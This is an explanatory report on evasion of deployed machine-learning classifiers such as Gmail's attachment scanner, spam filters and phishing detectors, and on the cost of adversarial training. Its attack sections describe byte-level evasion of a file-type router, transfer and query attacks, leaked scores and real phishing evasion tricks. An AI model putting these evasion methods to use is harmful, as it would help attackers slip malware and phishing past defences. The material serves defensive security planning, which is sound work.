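# The Cost of Making Deployed Machine-Learning Classifiers Resist Evasion

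## What evasion is and which parts of a deployed classifier can be changed

A machine-learning classifier is a program that sorts inputs into classes, such as spam and legitimate mail, using patterns learned from labelled examples. Operators use classifiers to filter email, detect malicious software (malware), stop fraudulent payments and moderate content. In each case, some of the people who supply the inputs want the classifier to get them wrong. Evasion means changing an input to a trained classifier so that the classifier misjudges it, without altering the training data. The problem is older than deep learning. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, traces evasion of spam filters to work from 2004 and the now common gradient-based attacks on neural networks to 2013.

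The usual remedy is adversarial training, which means retraining the model on simulated attacks. It helps but is expensive. Whether an operator needs it depends on what else in the system they could change instead, which is easier to see in a single example.

### One attachment, from arrival to verdict

*Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (Nasr, Fratantonio et al., 2025) describes how Gmail scans email attachments. Before any malware model runs, a signature scanner compares the file with known malware. A file-type router then identifies the type of file and sends it to a scanner that specialises in that type, such as PDFs or scripts. Gmail uses this order because the most advanced scanners are too slow to run on every file. Microsoft's email filter also begins by checking for known malware and file types. Later it opens attachments in a sandbox, an isolated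 environment where a file can run without doing harm.

Feature extraction then turns the file into a fixed-length list of numbers. *EMBER2024* (Joyce, Zak and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of 3.2 million files, uses 2,568 numbers for a Windows program and 696 for a PDF. The PDF's numbers cover its size, its first four bytes, how often each byte value occurs, how random the bytes look, and statistics on the text strings inside. A change to the file that leaves all these numbers the same cannot affect the model's output.

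The model maps the numbers to a score, here an estimated probability of 0.62 that the invoice is malicious. A separate part of the system, the decision layer, turns the score into an action. If this company blocks files that score 0.90 or more, holds those between 0.50 and 0.90 for inspection, and delivers the rest, it will hold the invoice for inspection.

Real services also separate the score from the action taken on it. Google's *Improving Malicious Document Detection in Gmail with Deep Learning* (2020) describes several scanners that run in parallel and all contribute to the verdict of one "decision engine". Microsoft's spam filter labels a message "spam" at a confidence level of 5 or 6 and "high confidence spam" at 7 to 9. Each customer's administrator then chooses whether to send such mail to the junk folder, quarantine it or delete it.

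In the last stage, analysts examine the files the service holds, and customers report false positives and false negatives. Their answers determine how each file is classified and also help build the next model. At the email-security company Proofpoint, errors that analysts confirm feed directly into evaluation and retraining, according to its *AI Model Card* (2026).

### Error rates and the operating point

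The detection rate is the share of malicious files that the service flags, and the false-positive rate is the share of legitimate files that it wrongly flags. Both rates depend on the threshold, which is the score at which the service starts flagging files. An operating point is a threshold together with the two rates it produces.

Suppose that 100,000 attachments arrive in a day and that 1,000 of them are malicious. With made-up but plausible counts, three thresholds on one model might give:

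| Threshold | Malicious files flagged | Malicious files missed | Legitimate files flagged | Detection rate | False-positive rate | Share of flags that are right |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.90 | 850 | 150 | 99 | 85% | 0.1% | 90% |
| 0.50 | 945 | 55 | 990 | 94.5% | 1% | 49% |
| 0.30 | 980 | 20 | 4,950 | 98% | 5% | 17% |

Going from 0.90 to 0.50 catches 95 more malicious files and flags 891 more legitimate ones. Those 986 files are the day's inspection queue.

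The middle row resembles a measured result. *Building an Adversarial Malware Dataset by Family and Type* (2026) reports a detection rate of 94.48% at a false-positive rate of 1% for the detector released with EMBER2024. Half of the files in that test set are malicious, so about 99% of the detector's flags would be correct. In the mail stream above, where one file in a hundred is malicious, nearly the same rates make about half of the flags wrong. An operator reading a benchmark has to redo this calculation for its own traffic.

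In practice, operators usually choose the false-positive rate first. *Getting Passive Aggressive About False Positives* (Raff, Filar and Holt, 2020) describes the normal procedure as picking a target, such as 0.1%, and then setting the threshold that meets it. *Transferable Cost-Aware Security Policy Implementation for Malware Detection Using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019) argues that organisations choose a rate at which their experts can still examine every alert. The volume of files scanned makes this a strict limit. By Google's count, Gmail's scanner was processing more than 300 billion attachments a week in 2020. If nearly all were legitimate, a false-positive rate of 0.1% would mean about 300 million wrong flags a week.

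A badly placed threshold can also make a decent model perform poorly. In the tests in *Don't Trust Us* (2026), the Android malware classifier Drebin missed roughly one malicious app in three at its original threshold. Re-tuning the threshold cut that to about one in six, but it also lowered precision, the share of flagged apps that are malicious, by 0.085 to 0.846.

### What evasion does to the service

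Suppose the sender of the invoice adapts to avoid detection. The file still has to open and do its harm, so the attacker looks for bytes that can change without breaking it, such as comments inside a PDF that PDF viewers don't display. Nasr and colleagues found such bytes in seven common formats and altered them until Gmail's file-type router, a neural network called Magika, misidentified the file's type. Changing 13 bytes was enough in 90% of cases. The router would then send a malicious PDF to a scanner built for another file type, so the attacker would not have to fool the PDF scanner.

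Nasr and colleagues got a malicious PDF through Gmail in this way, with Google's permission. They also had to remove the .pdf extension and start from a sample that popular antivirus products did not recognise, so 13 bytes alone would not have been enough. Google has since changed the router.

In the table, evasion moves files from "flagged" to "missed" and does not change the false-positive rate. If attackers rewrite 300 of the 945 files that the service catches at a threshold of 0.50, so that they score between 0.30 and 0.50, detection falls to 64.5%. The operator may not notice for some time, because a missed file raises no alert. Joyce and colleagues collected 6,315 malicious files that none of the roughly 70 antivirus products on the scanning site VirusTotal flagged at first. When the files were re-scanned at least 30 days later, five or more products flagged each file. Some of these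 files were probably new rather than deliberately disguised, but the gap in detection is the same for the operator either way.

Lowering the threshold to 0.30 would catch the 300 files but add 3,960 false positives a day. Attackers would also have a reason to aim for a score of 0.29.

Poisoning differs from evasion in that the attacker tampers with the training data, or with the model during training, so that the finished model is wrong from the start. An attacker could poison the attachment service's model by uploading doctored files to a public scanning site, letting antivirus products label them, and waiting for the service to train on the labeled files. Cleaning the training data helps against poisoning but not against evasion, which works on a model that was trained as its builders intended. However, a service that responds to evasion by retraining often on whatever files arrive gives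 poisoners more chances. NIST describes this problem in industrial control systems, where operators often retrain detectors on data collected during operation.

### What the attacker knows

How well evasion works depends heavily on what the attacker can learn about the system. With full access to the model (white-box access), the attacker can compute which bytes most affect its output and in which direction to change them. White-box access was possible for Gmail's router because Google had published Magika and was running the same weights in production.

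An attacker who can only query the classifier sends it files and observes how it responds. NIST distinguishes attacks that use the returned score from those that use only the final label, which are harder. Recent methods often succeed with fewer than 1,000 queries. For the attachment service, a query is an email to an account the attacker controls, and the response is whether the file arrives. A thousand near-copies of one PDF would be conspicuous, so the operator has some control over this kind of attack.

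The attacker's remaining option is a transfer attack, which means building a similar model, attacking that one, and sending the results to the real service. Nasr and colleagues trained a single substitute for Magika that differed from it only in the randomness of training. Files altered to fool the substitute also fooled Magika 35% of the time with 10 changed bytes, compared with 90% when the attacker had full access to Magika. Training more substitutes and fooling all of them at once closed much of that gap, so keeping the trained model secret mostly increases the computation an attacker needs.

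Leaked scores make a classifier easier to copy. NIST's *CVE-2019-20634 Detail* (2020), an entry in the US government's vulnerability database, records that Proofpoint's email filter wrote its scores into message headers, which outsiders could use to build a copycat model and craft emails that scored well. Proofpoint's *Response to CVE-2019-20634* (2020) disputed how much this mattered, pointing out that the scores concerned spam, not malware, and that the product did not use the leaked scores directly to block anything. The company's suggested fixes, stopping bounce messages from carrying the header to outsiders or removing the header altogether, do not change the model.

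Many real attackers seem to do none of this. NIST describes a study of a commercial phishing-page detector that sent cases it was unsure about to analysts. Among 4,600 of these cases, the researchers found 100 adversarial examples, which attackers had made by cropping, masking or blurring images. The sample doesn't include attacks that the detector confidently misclassified. Still, the study suggests that operators should review the cases their own classifiers send to analysts before paying to defend against the strongest attack in the literature.

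### Three places to intervene

An operator can change the model's weights, the input before the model receives it, or the decision that follows the score.

The weights are the numbers that training sets inside the model. Changing them nearly always means retraining, and the new model may behave differently on any file, including those the old one got right. Retraining also takes time. Raff and colleagues wrote in 2020 that customers who reported false positives could wait weeks to months for a corrected model. They propose a way to correct these errors without retraining. When a customer marks a file as a false positive, their method computes the smallest change to the model's last layer that corrects the error. This still changes the weights, and one wrongly marked file could do real damage, so they add a step that estimates the effect on accuracy before accepting the change.

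A change to the input requires retraining the model if it alters what ordinary files look like to the model. A check that rejects or reroutes some files before they reach the model needs no retraining, because the files that get through look the same as before. The defence that Nasr and colleagues built for Gmail does require retraining. It scrambles the router's input bytes with a secret key, using one round of a standard encryption method, so the router has to learn from scrambled bytes. A well-resourced attacker without the key had to change 50 bytes to succeed against the defended router 20% of the time.

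Changing the decision requires no retraining. Microsoft lets administrators choose among four phishing thresholds in a policy setting. At the standard level, the severity of the action depends on the model's confidence that a message is phishing. At the most aggressive level, the filter treats low, medium and high confidence as if they were very high. Microsoft warns that false positives become more likely as the setting goes up. *Adversarial classification* (Naveiro, Redondo and colleagues, 2018) starts from the same separation between estimating a probability and choosing an action, and adds the attacker's likely behaviour to the calculation.

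However, a decision layer that uses only the model's scores cannot always correct the model's errors. The deployed detector that Raff and colleagues studied kept flagging a group of 58 legitimate Office documents, most of them from two widely used financial tools. Their scores ran from near 0% to near 100%, so clearing them all by moving the threshold would have meant classifying almost every file as benign. Evasion can cause the opposite problem. If an attacker lowers a malicious file's score to 0.02, and thousands of legitimate files score about the same, no threshold will catch it at a tolerable false-positive rate. The case for leaving the model unchanged therefore depends largely on how often attackers can get scores that low with malicious files that still work, and on what information besides the score the decision layer can use.

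### What the operator pays for

Retraining against evasion brings five kinds of cost, and a decision layer brings two of its own:

- Adversarial training takes more computing time than ordinary training, because the training program has to produce attacks as it goes.
- Someone has to decide which changes an attacker can make and produce files that contain them and still work.
- Analysts have to label new and altered files, or check the labels that other tools supply.
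- A hardened model may lose clean accuracy, its accuracy on files that nobody has manipulated, and the operator pays for that in false positives and misses.
- A changed model needs testing, a trial alongside the old one, approval and a way back if it fails.
- A decision layer that holds more files for inspection uses more sandbox time and more of the analysts' day.
- The decision layer's thresholds and its assumptions about attackers go out of date, and someone has to test and reset them.

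## Estimating the computing cost of adversarial training

The extra computing time of adversarial training depends mostly on the number of steps in each attack the program makes on the model before updating its weights. An operator who knows how long an ordinary training run takes can estimate the time for an adversarial one with simple arithmetic, although a few common choices can double or triple the result.

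### The objective and its two loops

Ordinary training looks for the weights with the lowest average loss, where the loss measures how wrong the model's output is on one example. Adversarial training looks for the weights with the lowest average loss after an attacker has altered each example as harmfully as the rules allow:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\,\max_{\delta \in S} L\big(f_{\theta}(x+\delta),\, y\big)\right]$$

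Here x is an input, y is its correct label, θ stands for the weights, f is the model and L is the loss. E is the average over the training examples. The attacker adds a change δ to the input, and the perturbation set S contains the changes the defender assumes an attacker can make. In most research on images, S contains every change that alters no pixel's brightness by more than a fixed amount, often 8 on a scale of 255. For an email attachment, S should contain only changes that leave the file working.

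The formula describes two nested loops. The inner loop holds the weights fixed and searches for the change to each input that raises the loss most. The outer loop adjusts the weights to lower the loss on the altered inputs. Old attacks work less well against the new weights, so the inner loop has to search again for the next batch. Gupta, Dube and Verma (2020), in *Improving the affordability of robustness training for DNNs*, saved the attacks from each stage of a training run and tested them on the finished model. The model classified the early ones almost as accurately as unaltered images. An operator who generated all the attacks once, at the start, would mostly be training on attacks that no longer work.

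Solving the inner problem exactly is infeasible during training, as De Palma, Durand and colleagues (2024) explain in *On Using Certified Training towards Empirical Robustness*. Training programs approximate it instead, usually with projected gradient descent (PGD). One PGD step is:

$$\delta_{t} = \mathrm{proj}_{S}\Big(\delta_{t-1} + \alpha \,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_{\delta} L(f_{\theta}(x+\delta_{t-1}),\, y)\big)\Big)$$

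The program runs the altered input forward through the model to get the loss. It then works backward through the model to find the gradient, which shows for each pixel whether a higher value would raise or lower the loss. Using only the gradient's sign, it moves every pixel by a fixed amount α in the direction that raises the loss. Finally, it resets any pixel that has passed the limit to that limit (the "proj" in the formula).

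*Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024) uses a limit of 8 brightness levels and a step of 2. Suppose a pixel starts at a random offset of +3 and brightening it keeps raising the loss. The offset goes to +5, then +7, then +9, which the projection cuts to +8. Ten steps produce a strong attack but not necessarily the strongest one, so a model that withstands PGD may still fail against a better search. PGD also needs a gradient, so it works on neural networks but not on a detector built from decision trees, which needs a different attack that takes a different amount of computation.

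### What an attack step costs

Each attack step takes a forward pass and a backward pass through the model, as does an ordinary weight update. The usual rule of thumb is therefore that adversarial training with K attack steps per weight update takes about K+1 times as much computation as ordinary training.

*Adversarial Logit Pairing* (2018) used an even simpler estimate, multiplying the ordinary training time by the number of attack steps. It applied PGD training to ImageNet, a collection of about 1.28 million photographs in 1,000 classes, and needed 53 machines running in parallel. A year later, *When NAS Meets Robustness* (2019) reported that ImageNet required hundreds of graphics processors (GPUs) for several days.

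The K+1 rule overestimates the compute needed for adversarial training, because the backward pass in an attack step takes less compute than the one in a weight update. Bartoldson and colleagues count the operations in each. In ordinary training, the backward pass takes about twice as much compute as the forward pass, so an update takes as much as three forward passes. An attack step needs the gradient for the input but not for the weights, so its backward pass takes only about as much compute as one forward pass, and the whole step takes as much as two. By this count, K attack steps and an update take as much compute as 2K + 3 forward passes, which is 1 + 2K/3 times as much as ordinary training. For ten steps, the ratio is 7.7, compared with 11 under the K+1 rule.

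Measured times are lower still. Gupta and colleagues timed two networks on CIFAR-10, a set of 60,000 small colour images in ten classes, using the same hardware and number of epochs (passes through the training data) for both kinds of training. Zhou, Zhou and colleagues timed a smaller network on the same images in *Mitigating Feature Gap for Adversarial Robustness by Feature Disentanglement* (2024). The newest timings are from August 2026, in *Adversarial Training Without Input Gradients via Low-Rank Householder Expansions*, for which Johnson and Rim trained a small network on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, with 1 to 40 attack steps.

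| Source | Network and data | Attack steps | Ordinary training | Adversarial training | Ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gupta and colleagues | ResNet-50, CIFAR-10 | 10 | 1.1 hours | 6.8 hours | 6.2 |
| Gupta and colleagues | WideResNet-28x10, CIFAR-10 | 10 | 2.2 hours | 14.7 hours | 6.7 |
| Zhou and colleagues | ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 10 (assumed) | 6.0 seconds per epoch | 37 seconds per epoch | 6.2 |
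| Johnson and Rim | Small network, MNIST | 10 | 5.4 seconds per epoch | 32.3 seconds per epoch | 6.0 |
| Johnson and Rim | Small network, MNIST | 40 | 5.4 seconds per epoch | 110.5 seconds per epoch | 20.5 |

The four ratios agree surprisingly well for networks this different, on hardware several years apart. Johnson and Rim fit their timings with a straight line, 5.4 + 2.65K seconds per epoch, so each attack step adds about half the time of an ordinary epoch. The other three ratios imply between 0.5 and 0.6. Operation counts probably overstate the ratio because an ordinary update also includes work that the attack steps don't repeat, such as loading the data and changing the weights. In their introduction, Johnson and Rim say adversarial training takes roughly K times as long as ordinary training, which is about double what they measured.

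### A worked estimate

Suppose an attachment-scanning service uses a neural network for which ordinary training takes 100 GPU-hours, and a GPU-hour costs $2. Both numbers are made up, and an operator would replace them with its own.

| Attack steps (K) | GPU-hours by the K+1 rule | GPU-hours by counting operations (1 + 2K/3) | GPU-hours at the measured rate (1 + K/2) | Dollars at the measured rate |
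| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3 | 400 | 300 | 250 | 500 |
| 10 | 1,100 | 767 | 600 | 1,200 |
| 40 | 4,100 | 2,767 | 2,100 | 4,200 |

The K+1 rule overstates the cost by more than 80% for ten steps and by nearly 100% for forty, but it's still useful as an upper limit for a first budget. A service that retrained every month with ten-step attacks would spend $14,400 a year on these runs instead of $2,400. Computing costs are unlikely to make adversarial training unaffordable for a model of this size, but they could easily do so for one that costs a million dollars to train.

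The best way to find the ratio for a particular model is to time a few hundred ordinary updates and a few hundred adversarial ones. This takes minutes and avoids arguments about which formula applies.

### Where the rule fails

These ratios compare one epoch of adversarial training with one epoch of ordinary training for the same model. They assume that the program attacks every example once and trains only on the altered version. In practice, training recipes often break at least one of these assumptions.

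Training on a mix of clean and attacked examples can take less or more computation than training on attacked examples alone. *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale* (2016) recommended putting both kinds in each batch. Attacking only half the examples in a batch halves the computation for the attack, so ten-step training takes about 3.5 times as much computation as ordinary training instead of 6 times. But many recipes train on both versions of every example, which makes the update larger without reducing the computation for the attack. TRADES, a popular method of this kind, compares the model's outputs on the clean and attacked versions of each input. Bartoldson and colleagues count 27 forward passes for a ten-step TRADES update: 20 for the attack, 1 for the clean output that the attack needs and 6 for the enlarged update. That is nine times the computation of an ordinary update. Zhou and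 colleagues measured 53 seconds per epoch for TRADES, or 8.8 times their ordinary 6 seconds, so the measured time closely matches the count here.

The computing needed for adversarial training also depends on the number of epochs. Over a whole run, Zhou and colleagues report 590 seconds for ordinary training and 4,440 for PGD training. This ratio of 7.5 is higher than the per-epoch ratio of 6.2 because the PGD run lasted 120 epochs and the ordinary one 100. In *Generalist++*, an ImageNet study from October 2025, Wang, Mo and colleagues (2025) cut their attacks from 10 steps to 3 to save computing, but doubled the number of epochs so that training on such a large dataset would converge. At the measured rate, three-step training takes 2.5 times as much computing per epoch as ordinary training. Doubling the epochs raises the total to 5 times that of an ordinary run of the original length, which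 is twice what an operator would estimate from the number of attack steps alone.

Robust models also tend to need more capacity and more data. The CIFAR-10 training set has 50,000 images, but some researchers have added as many as 50 million synthetic ones to improve adversarial training, and Bartoldson and colleagues added 500 million. If the hardened model takes twice as much computation to run as the one it replaces, the attack and the update both take twice as much, and so does scoring each file afterwards.

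Finally, the computing cost depends on the number of runs. Johnson and Rim chose their final model from 25 random starting points, each trained for up to 70 epochs. At their 12.7 seconds per epoch, that would take up to 6.2 hours. They trained the undefended model in a single ordinary run of 20 epochs, which takes under two minutes. Few production teams would try 25 starting points, but adversarial training adds settings that need tuning, and failed attempts add to the computing time.

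A fuller estimate therefore multiplies the ordinary training cost by five things:

- the attack ratio, about 1 + K/2
- the increase in epochs or examples
- the increase in cost per example from a larger model
- the number of full runs, including tuning
- the number of times a year that the operator retrains

With ten attack steps, 20% more epochs, a model that needs twice as much compute per example and three runs, each release in the example above takes 4,320 GPU-hours and costs $8,640, instead of taking the 600 GPU-hours in the table. The attack accounts for a factor of 6, and the other three choices together account for a factor of 7.2.

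### Cheaper ways to train

Researchers have tried for years to reduce the computation in the inner loop. Zhou and colleagues' comparison of methods on ResNet-18 summarizes the state of this work in 2024. The last column gives accuracy under AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks, with changes limited to the usual 8 brightness levels.

| Method | Total time (seconds) | Multiple of ordinary training | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack |
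| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| PGD training | 4,440 | 7.5 | 84.4% | 43.7% |
| TRADES | 6,360 | 10.8 | 82.4% | 48.5% |
| "Free" training | 1,188 | 2.0 | 78.4% | 36.0% |
| Single-step with gradient alignment | 2,052 | 3.5 | 80.1% | 43.4% |
| Fast training with adaptive step size | 1,080 | 1.8 | 81.2% | 45.4% |
| Plain robust fine-tuning | 1,330 | 2.3 | 83.9% | 45.5% |
| Zhou and colleagues' fine-tuning | 1,510 | 2.6 | 84.9% | 47.4% |

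Zhou and colleagues copied the results for the three fast methods in the middle from an earlier paper. PGD training took almost exactly as long in that paper as in their own tests, so the times are comparable.

"Free" adversarial training, introduced in 2019, computes the gradients for the weights and the input in a single backward pass, so each pass improves both the model and the attack. It repeats this several times on the same batch and carries the attack over from one repeat to the next. *When NAS Meets Robustness* used four repeats to keep the computation on ImageNet manageable. The attack is always slightly out of date because the weights change at every repeat. In the table above, the method's accuracy is nearly eight points lower than PGD's under attack and six points lower on clean data. The method's inventors claimed a roughly sevenfold saving on CIFAR-10 but warned that a badly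 chosen setting drastically reduces clean accuracy. Gupta and colleagues objected that finding a good setting may take several runs, which uses up part of the saving.

Gupta and colleagues proposed starting with ordinary training and adding attacks later, because early attacks contribute little to the final model. Their program switches to adversarial training when the ordinary training loss levels off. The method cut training time by a factor of up to 2.5 with similar or better accuracy. Switching too late, after the schedule had reduced the learning rate (the size of each weight update), lowered both clean accuracy and accuracy under attack.

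Single-step training cuts K to one. The original version, the fast gradient sign method, takes one step as large as the limit allows, so every pixel with a nonzero gradient ends up at the edge of its permitted range. In Johnson and Rim's timings, single-step training took about 1.4 times as long as ordinary training, which would be well worth the extra time if it worked reliably.

Single-step adversarial training can suffer catastrophic overfitting, in which the model's accuracy against multi-step attacks suddenly drops to almost zero partway through training, while its accuracy against the single-step attack stays high or even jumps. In De Palma and colleagues' tests on CIFAR-10, this happened about midway through a 30-epoch run at the usual perturbation limit of 8 brightness levels. At a limit of 24, robustness had vanished by the third epoch. One large step finds a damaging change only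 if the loss rises in a nearly straight line across the perturbation set, and the collapse is closely linked to the loss ceasing to behave this way. The model learns to handle the points where the training attack lands but stays vulnerable elsewhere. An operator who tested the model only with the training attack would miss this failure, so single-step training needs a regular check with a multi-step attack, at least on a sample.

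Adding random noise before the step prevents the collapse at small and moderate limits and requires no extra computing. At larger limits even the best noise-based method fails, and training also needs a penalty that keeps the loss nearly linear. One such penalty, gradient alignment, is the reason single-step training in the table takes 3.5 times as much computing as ordinary training. De Palma and colleagues borrowed penalties from certified training, which aims for mathematical guarantees of robustness. Their fastest version adds about one forward pass to each update. At the limit of 24, their penalties made single-step training more robust than five-step PGD training, with less computing.

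Results on larger images are less encouraging. Wang and colleagues compared a fast single-step method with standard adversarial training on ImageNet, using a ResNet-50 network and a limit of 4 brightness levels. The fast method reached 26.2% accuracy under attack and 55.6% on clean images, compared with 35.0% and 64.0% for standard adversarial training. A drop of more than eight points on both measures is a large loss for a classifier that handles mostly legitimate traffic.

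Johnson and Rim's 2026 method removes the search for adversarial examples. As an input passes through the network, the method calculates the directions in which the network amplifies small changes most, using only the pattern of active and inactive units. It then penalises the model if movement in those directions would change the answer. This takes about as much computation as 2.8 PGD steps per epoch, or 12.7 seconds compared with 110.5 for 40-step training.

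For very small changes, up to 1.2% of the input's overall size, the resulting model was as robust as one trained with 40-step attacks. At 15%, it kept 60.3% accuracy, compared with 76.0% for the 40-step model. The method describes the network's behaviour only very close to each input, and larger changes take an attacker outside that region. Johnson and Rim tested it only on MNIST, and they note that single-step methods still need less computation. The result is interesting, but it is too early for an operator to base a budget on it.

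### Fine-tuning a model that already exists

Robust fine-tuning starts from a deployed classifier's existing weights and runs adversarial training for a short time, so the operator does not have to repeat ordinary training. In Zhou and colleagues' tests, plain fine-tuning took 20 epochs at 37 seconds each, or about 740 seconds, which is 1.25 times the original training time. The table lists 1,330 seconds because it includes the 590 seconds of ordinary training. Training from scratch with PGD took six times as long as the fine-tuning and produced a slightly less robust model.

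Fine-tuning an existing model lowers the estimate more than any of the tricks for shrinking the inner loop. With a baseline of 100 GPU-hours, hardening the model would take around 125 GPU-hours instead of 600 or 750. The effect on accuracy under attack is harder to determine. TRADES kept a small lead over the best fine-tuning method on ResNet-18, but fine-tuning did better on a larger network. Zhou and colleagues lacked the computing resources to test on ImageNet, so their evidence covers only small images.

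For large pretrained models, adversarial training usually means fine-tuning, which can still require a lot of computation. Much of the recent work uses CLIP, a model that matches images with text descriptions. *Quality Text, Robust Vision* (2025) reports about 10 hours on one A100 GPU for a mid-sized CLIP model and about 6 days on four A100s, or 576 GPU-hours, for a larger one. The larger model has only a few times as many parameters, so its size alone is unlikely to explain the gap, and extrapolating from a small trial could mislead an operator. Captioning the training images with a language model took two more A100s about 10 days, or 480 GPU-hours.

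*Robustness in Both Domains* (2025) used eight A100s and ten-step attacks to harden two still larger CLIP image encoders, but cut the planned training from 20,000 updates to 10,000 because computing was limited. *Finetune Like You Pretrain* (2026) used a single A100 and reached an average accuracy of 38.4% under attacks limited to 1 brightness level. Fine-tuning a general-purpose model to resist attacks can therefore take little computing, but the published protection is partial even against tiny changes.

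### How much robustness more computing buys

For several years, more computing and better methods produced steady gains. Debenedetti, Wan and colleagues (2023) note in *Scaling Compute Is Not All You Need for Adversarial Robustness* that the best accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10 rose from 44% to 71% in six years. But they found that extra computing improves adversarial training less than it improves ordinary training, and that some of the leading results were hard to reproduce exactly.

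Bartoldson and colleagues estimated the limits of adversarial training by training hundreds of models and fitting a formula with three terms: one that shrinks as the model grows, one that shrinks as the data grows, and a constant that remains however large both become. An earlier record run had reached 70.7% accuracy under attack. With better settings and the same amount of computing, they reached 71.6% with a model less than a third of the size. Their best model reached 73.7% and took more than 10^21 arithmetic operations to train.

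This is probably one of the largest adversarial training runs so far with a published operation count, and it used images 32 pixels wide. *Double Visual Defense* (2025) may well have used more computation, since it trained CLIP on attacked images from the start of web-scale pretraining, while earlier work had only fine-tuned the finished model.

At the processor speed that Bartoldson and colleagues assume, 10^21 operations would keep one H100-class GPU busy for only about four weeks, though real runs are slower. But further gains would take far more computing. Their formula predicts that accuracy under attack levels off near 90%, about what people achieve on the same images, and that reaching that level would take around 10^30 operations. That is up to a billion times the computing of their best run, or 25,000 GPUs working for 3,000 years.

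The perturbation set accounts for part of the ceiling. Three members of the team examined the 2,629 attacked images that fooled their best model. In 727 of them, they and GPT-4 could not reliably recognise the labelled object because the attack had erased it or turned it into something else. Training cannot fix those cases. The equivalent in security would be training a detector on "malicious" files that the attack has broken.

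They found that halving a model from its most efficient size, and training it on more data to compensate, raises the compute needed for training by only about 10%. A service that scores billions of files would quickly save that much by running the smaller model.

Using larger models or more training data also improves robustness somewhat without any attacks during training, at least against cruder manipulation. Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, tested 36 image models with attacks such as geometric masks, colour changes and visual corruption. On average, the attack success rate was about 13 percentage points lower for a model ten times larger, but only about 3 points lower with ten times more training data. None of these attacks used the model's gradients, so the results provide little evidence about resistance to PGD.

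The newest scaling estimate is for text, which is closer to spam filtering and content moderation. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (Canale, 2026) reanalysed public data on adversarial training of classifiers built from Pythia, a family of open language models. The computing needed to bring the attack's success rate below 10% grew as the model's size to the power 0.60 (95% interval 0.42 to 0.78). A classifier ten times larger would need about four times as much computing (range 2.6 to 6) to reach the same target. Pretraining computing would grow faster, so adversarial training takes a smaller share of the total as models get larger.

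This is more encouraging than the CIFAR-10 results, but Canale estimates the computing needed to reach a fixed and fairly modest target, while Bartoldson and colleagues examine how far robustness can go. The training recipe in the Pythia data also changed with model size, and Canale shows that fits on small models can underestimate how fast the required computing grows for large ones. The target also assumes a particular attack. The study that produced the data found that additional computing helped attackers more than it helped adversarial training, so an operator who reaches 10% against today's attack may need further training when attackers use more computing.

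## Choosing the attacks to defend against and pricing their production

The estimates so far assume that an attack step is one forward and one backward pass through a neural network, which is reasonable for images. To attack a malware detector with a real program, the defender may have to edit the file, run it in a sandbox to check that it still works, and then score it. *On The Empirical Effectiveness of Unrealistic Adversarial Hardening Against Realistic Adversarial Attacks* (Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and colleagues, 2022) reports times for both kinds of attack on malware. PGD took 0.002 seconds per example, and an attack that produces working Windows programs took 45.3 seconds. Attacking 10,000 malicious files once would therefore take 20 seconds with PGD and 126 hours with the other attack. Few other choices affect the budget this much, so an operator should decide which attacks to train against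 before buying computing capacity.

### How attackers get past classifiers in practice

Most published defences assume an attacker who uses the model's gradients. Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022), in *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, argue that actual attackers use simple tactics, and that this is why security teams have not prioritised such defences. They searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports about AI failures, and found no incident that stemmed from gradient computations or adversarial examples. They also conducted the study of a phishing-page detector that NIST describes. In July 2022, the detector gave uncertain results for 9,000 pages. The vast majority were unlike anything in its training data, and the tricks they found in a small subset of the rest had been known for decades.

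In a 2021 contest, teams had to get phishing pages past a detector they could not inspect, using as few queries as possible. The winners needed 320 queries and the third-placed team 608, and both relied only on what they knew about phishing. The third-placed team submitted first and the winners last, so the winners may have taken longer because they were saving queries. Researchers rarely count that time. Of 88 papers on attacking or defending machine learning at four leading security conferences from 2019 to 2021, only three gave any cost in dollars, and none included human effort.

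Newer field evidence is mostly consistent with this. In *Evaluating the Effectiveness and Robustness of Visual Similarity-based Phishing Detection Models*, Ji, Lee and colleagues (2024) ran seven detectors on 451,000 real phishing sites and examined 6,000 of the failures by hand. Attackers had removed logos or login forms, changed a logo's colours, or written a brand name in capitals.

In *A Closer Look At Modern Evasive Phishing Emails*, Boulila, Dacier and colleagues studied emails that got past the commercial filters of five companies between January and October 2024 and that employees then reported. At least 270 messages contained a long run of line breaks and random text, which dilutes the suspicious part. Another 35 had faulty QR codes with stray characters before the web address. Phone cameras ignored them, but two of three leading email-security products failed to find the link. Of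 the messages that tried to steal passwords, 74.4% led to pages behind Cloudflare Turnstile, a free service that blocks automated visitors.

Adversarial training would not help against the last two tricks, because they keep the classifier from seeing the malicious content. The trick that most resembles an academic attack also needs no gradients. It was a script on 167 pages that shifted every colour by four degrees, probably to mislead tools that compare a page's appearance with that of the genuine page.

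*A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) similarly argues that outsiders can't see a network intrusion detector's gradients or easily query it, and that defences against gradient attacks require a lot of resources for the protection they give.

The newer evidence, like the sample of uncertain phishing pages, covers only attacks that somebody noticed. Apruzzese and colleagues say they cannot yet prove their answer about gradients. Nasr and colleagues point out that an attacker can also search effectively without gradients, for instance by trying random byte changes and keeping the best. Still, gradient attacks are probably more useful to an operator as a stress test than as the first thing to train against.

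### What evasion costs the attacker

Defenders can also choose which attacks to defend against by finding the changes that take the attacker the least effort. Allagan, Elbakary and colleagues (2026) did this in *Robustness, Cost, and Attack-Surface Concentration in Phishing Detection*, using a benchmark of 11,055 websites. Each site has 30 features, which can be phishing-like, neutral or legitimate. They scored each change by effort, giving 1 to a change the attacker can make within a day, such as installing a free security certificate, and 4 to one that takes weeks, such as building up a domain's age or traffic. For 300 phishing sites that all four of their models detected, they used an exact search to find the set of changes with the lowest total score that would let each site evade detection.

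The median cost was 2 for every model, from simple logistic regression to XGBoost, which combines many decision trees. Between 82% and 96% of the changes were to three features. Restricting the models to eight features, mostly expensive ones, left the median at 2 because the certificate feature was still among them.

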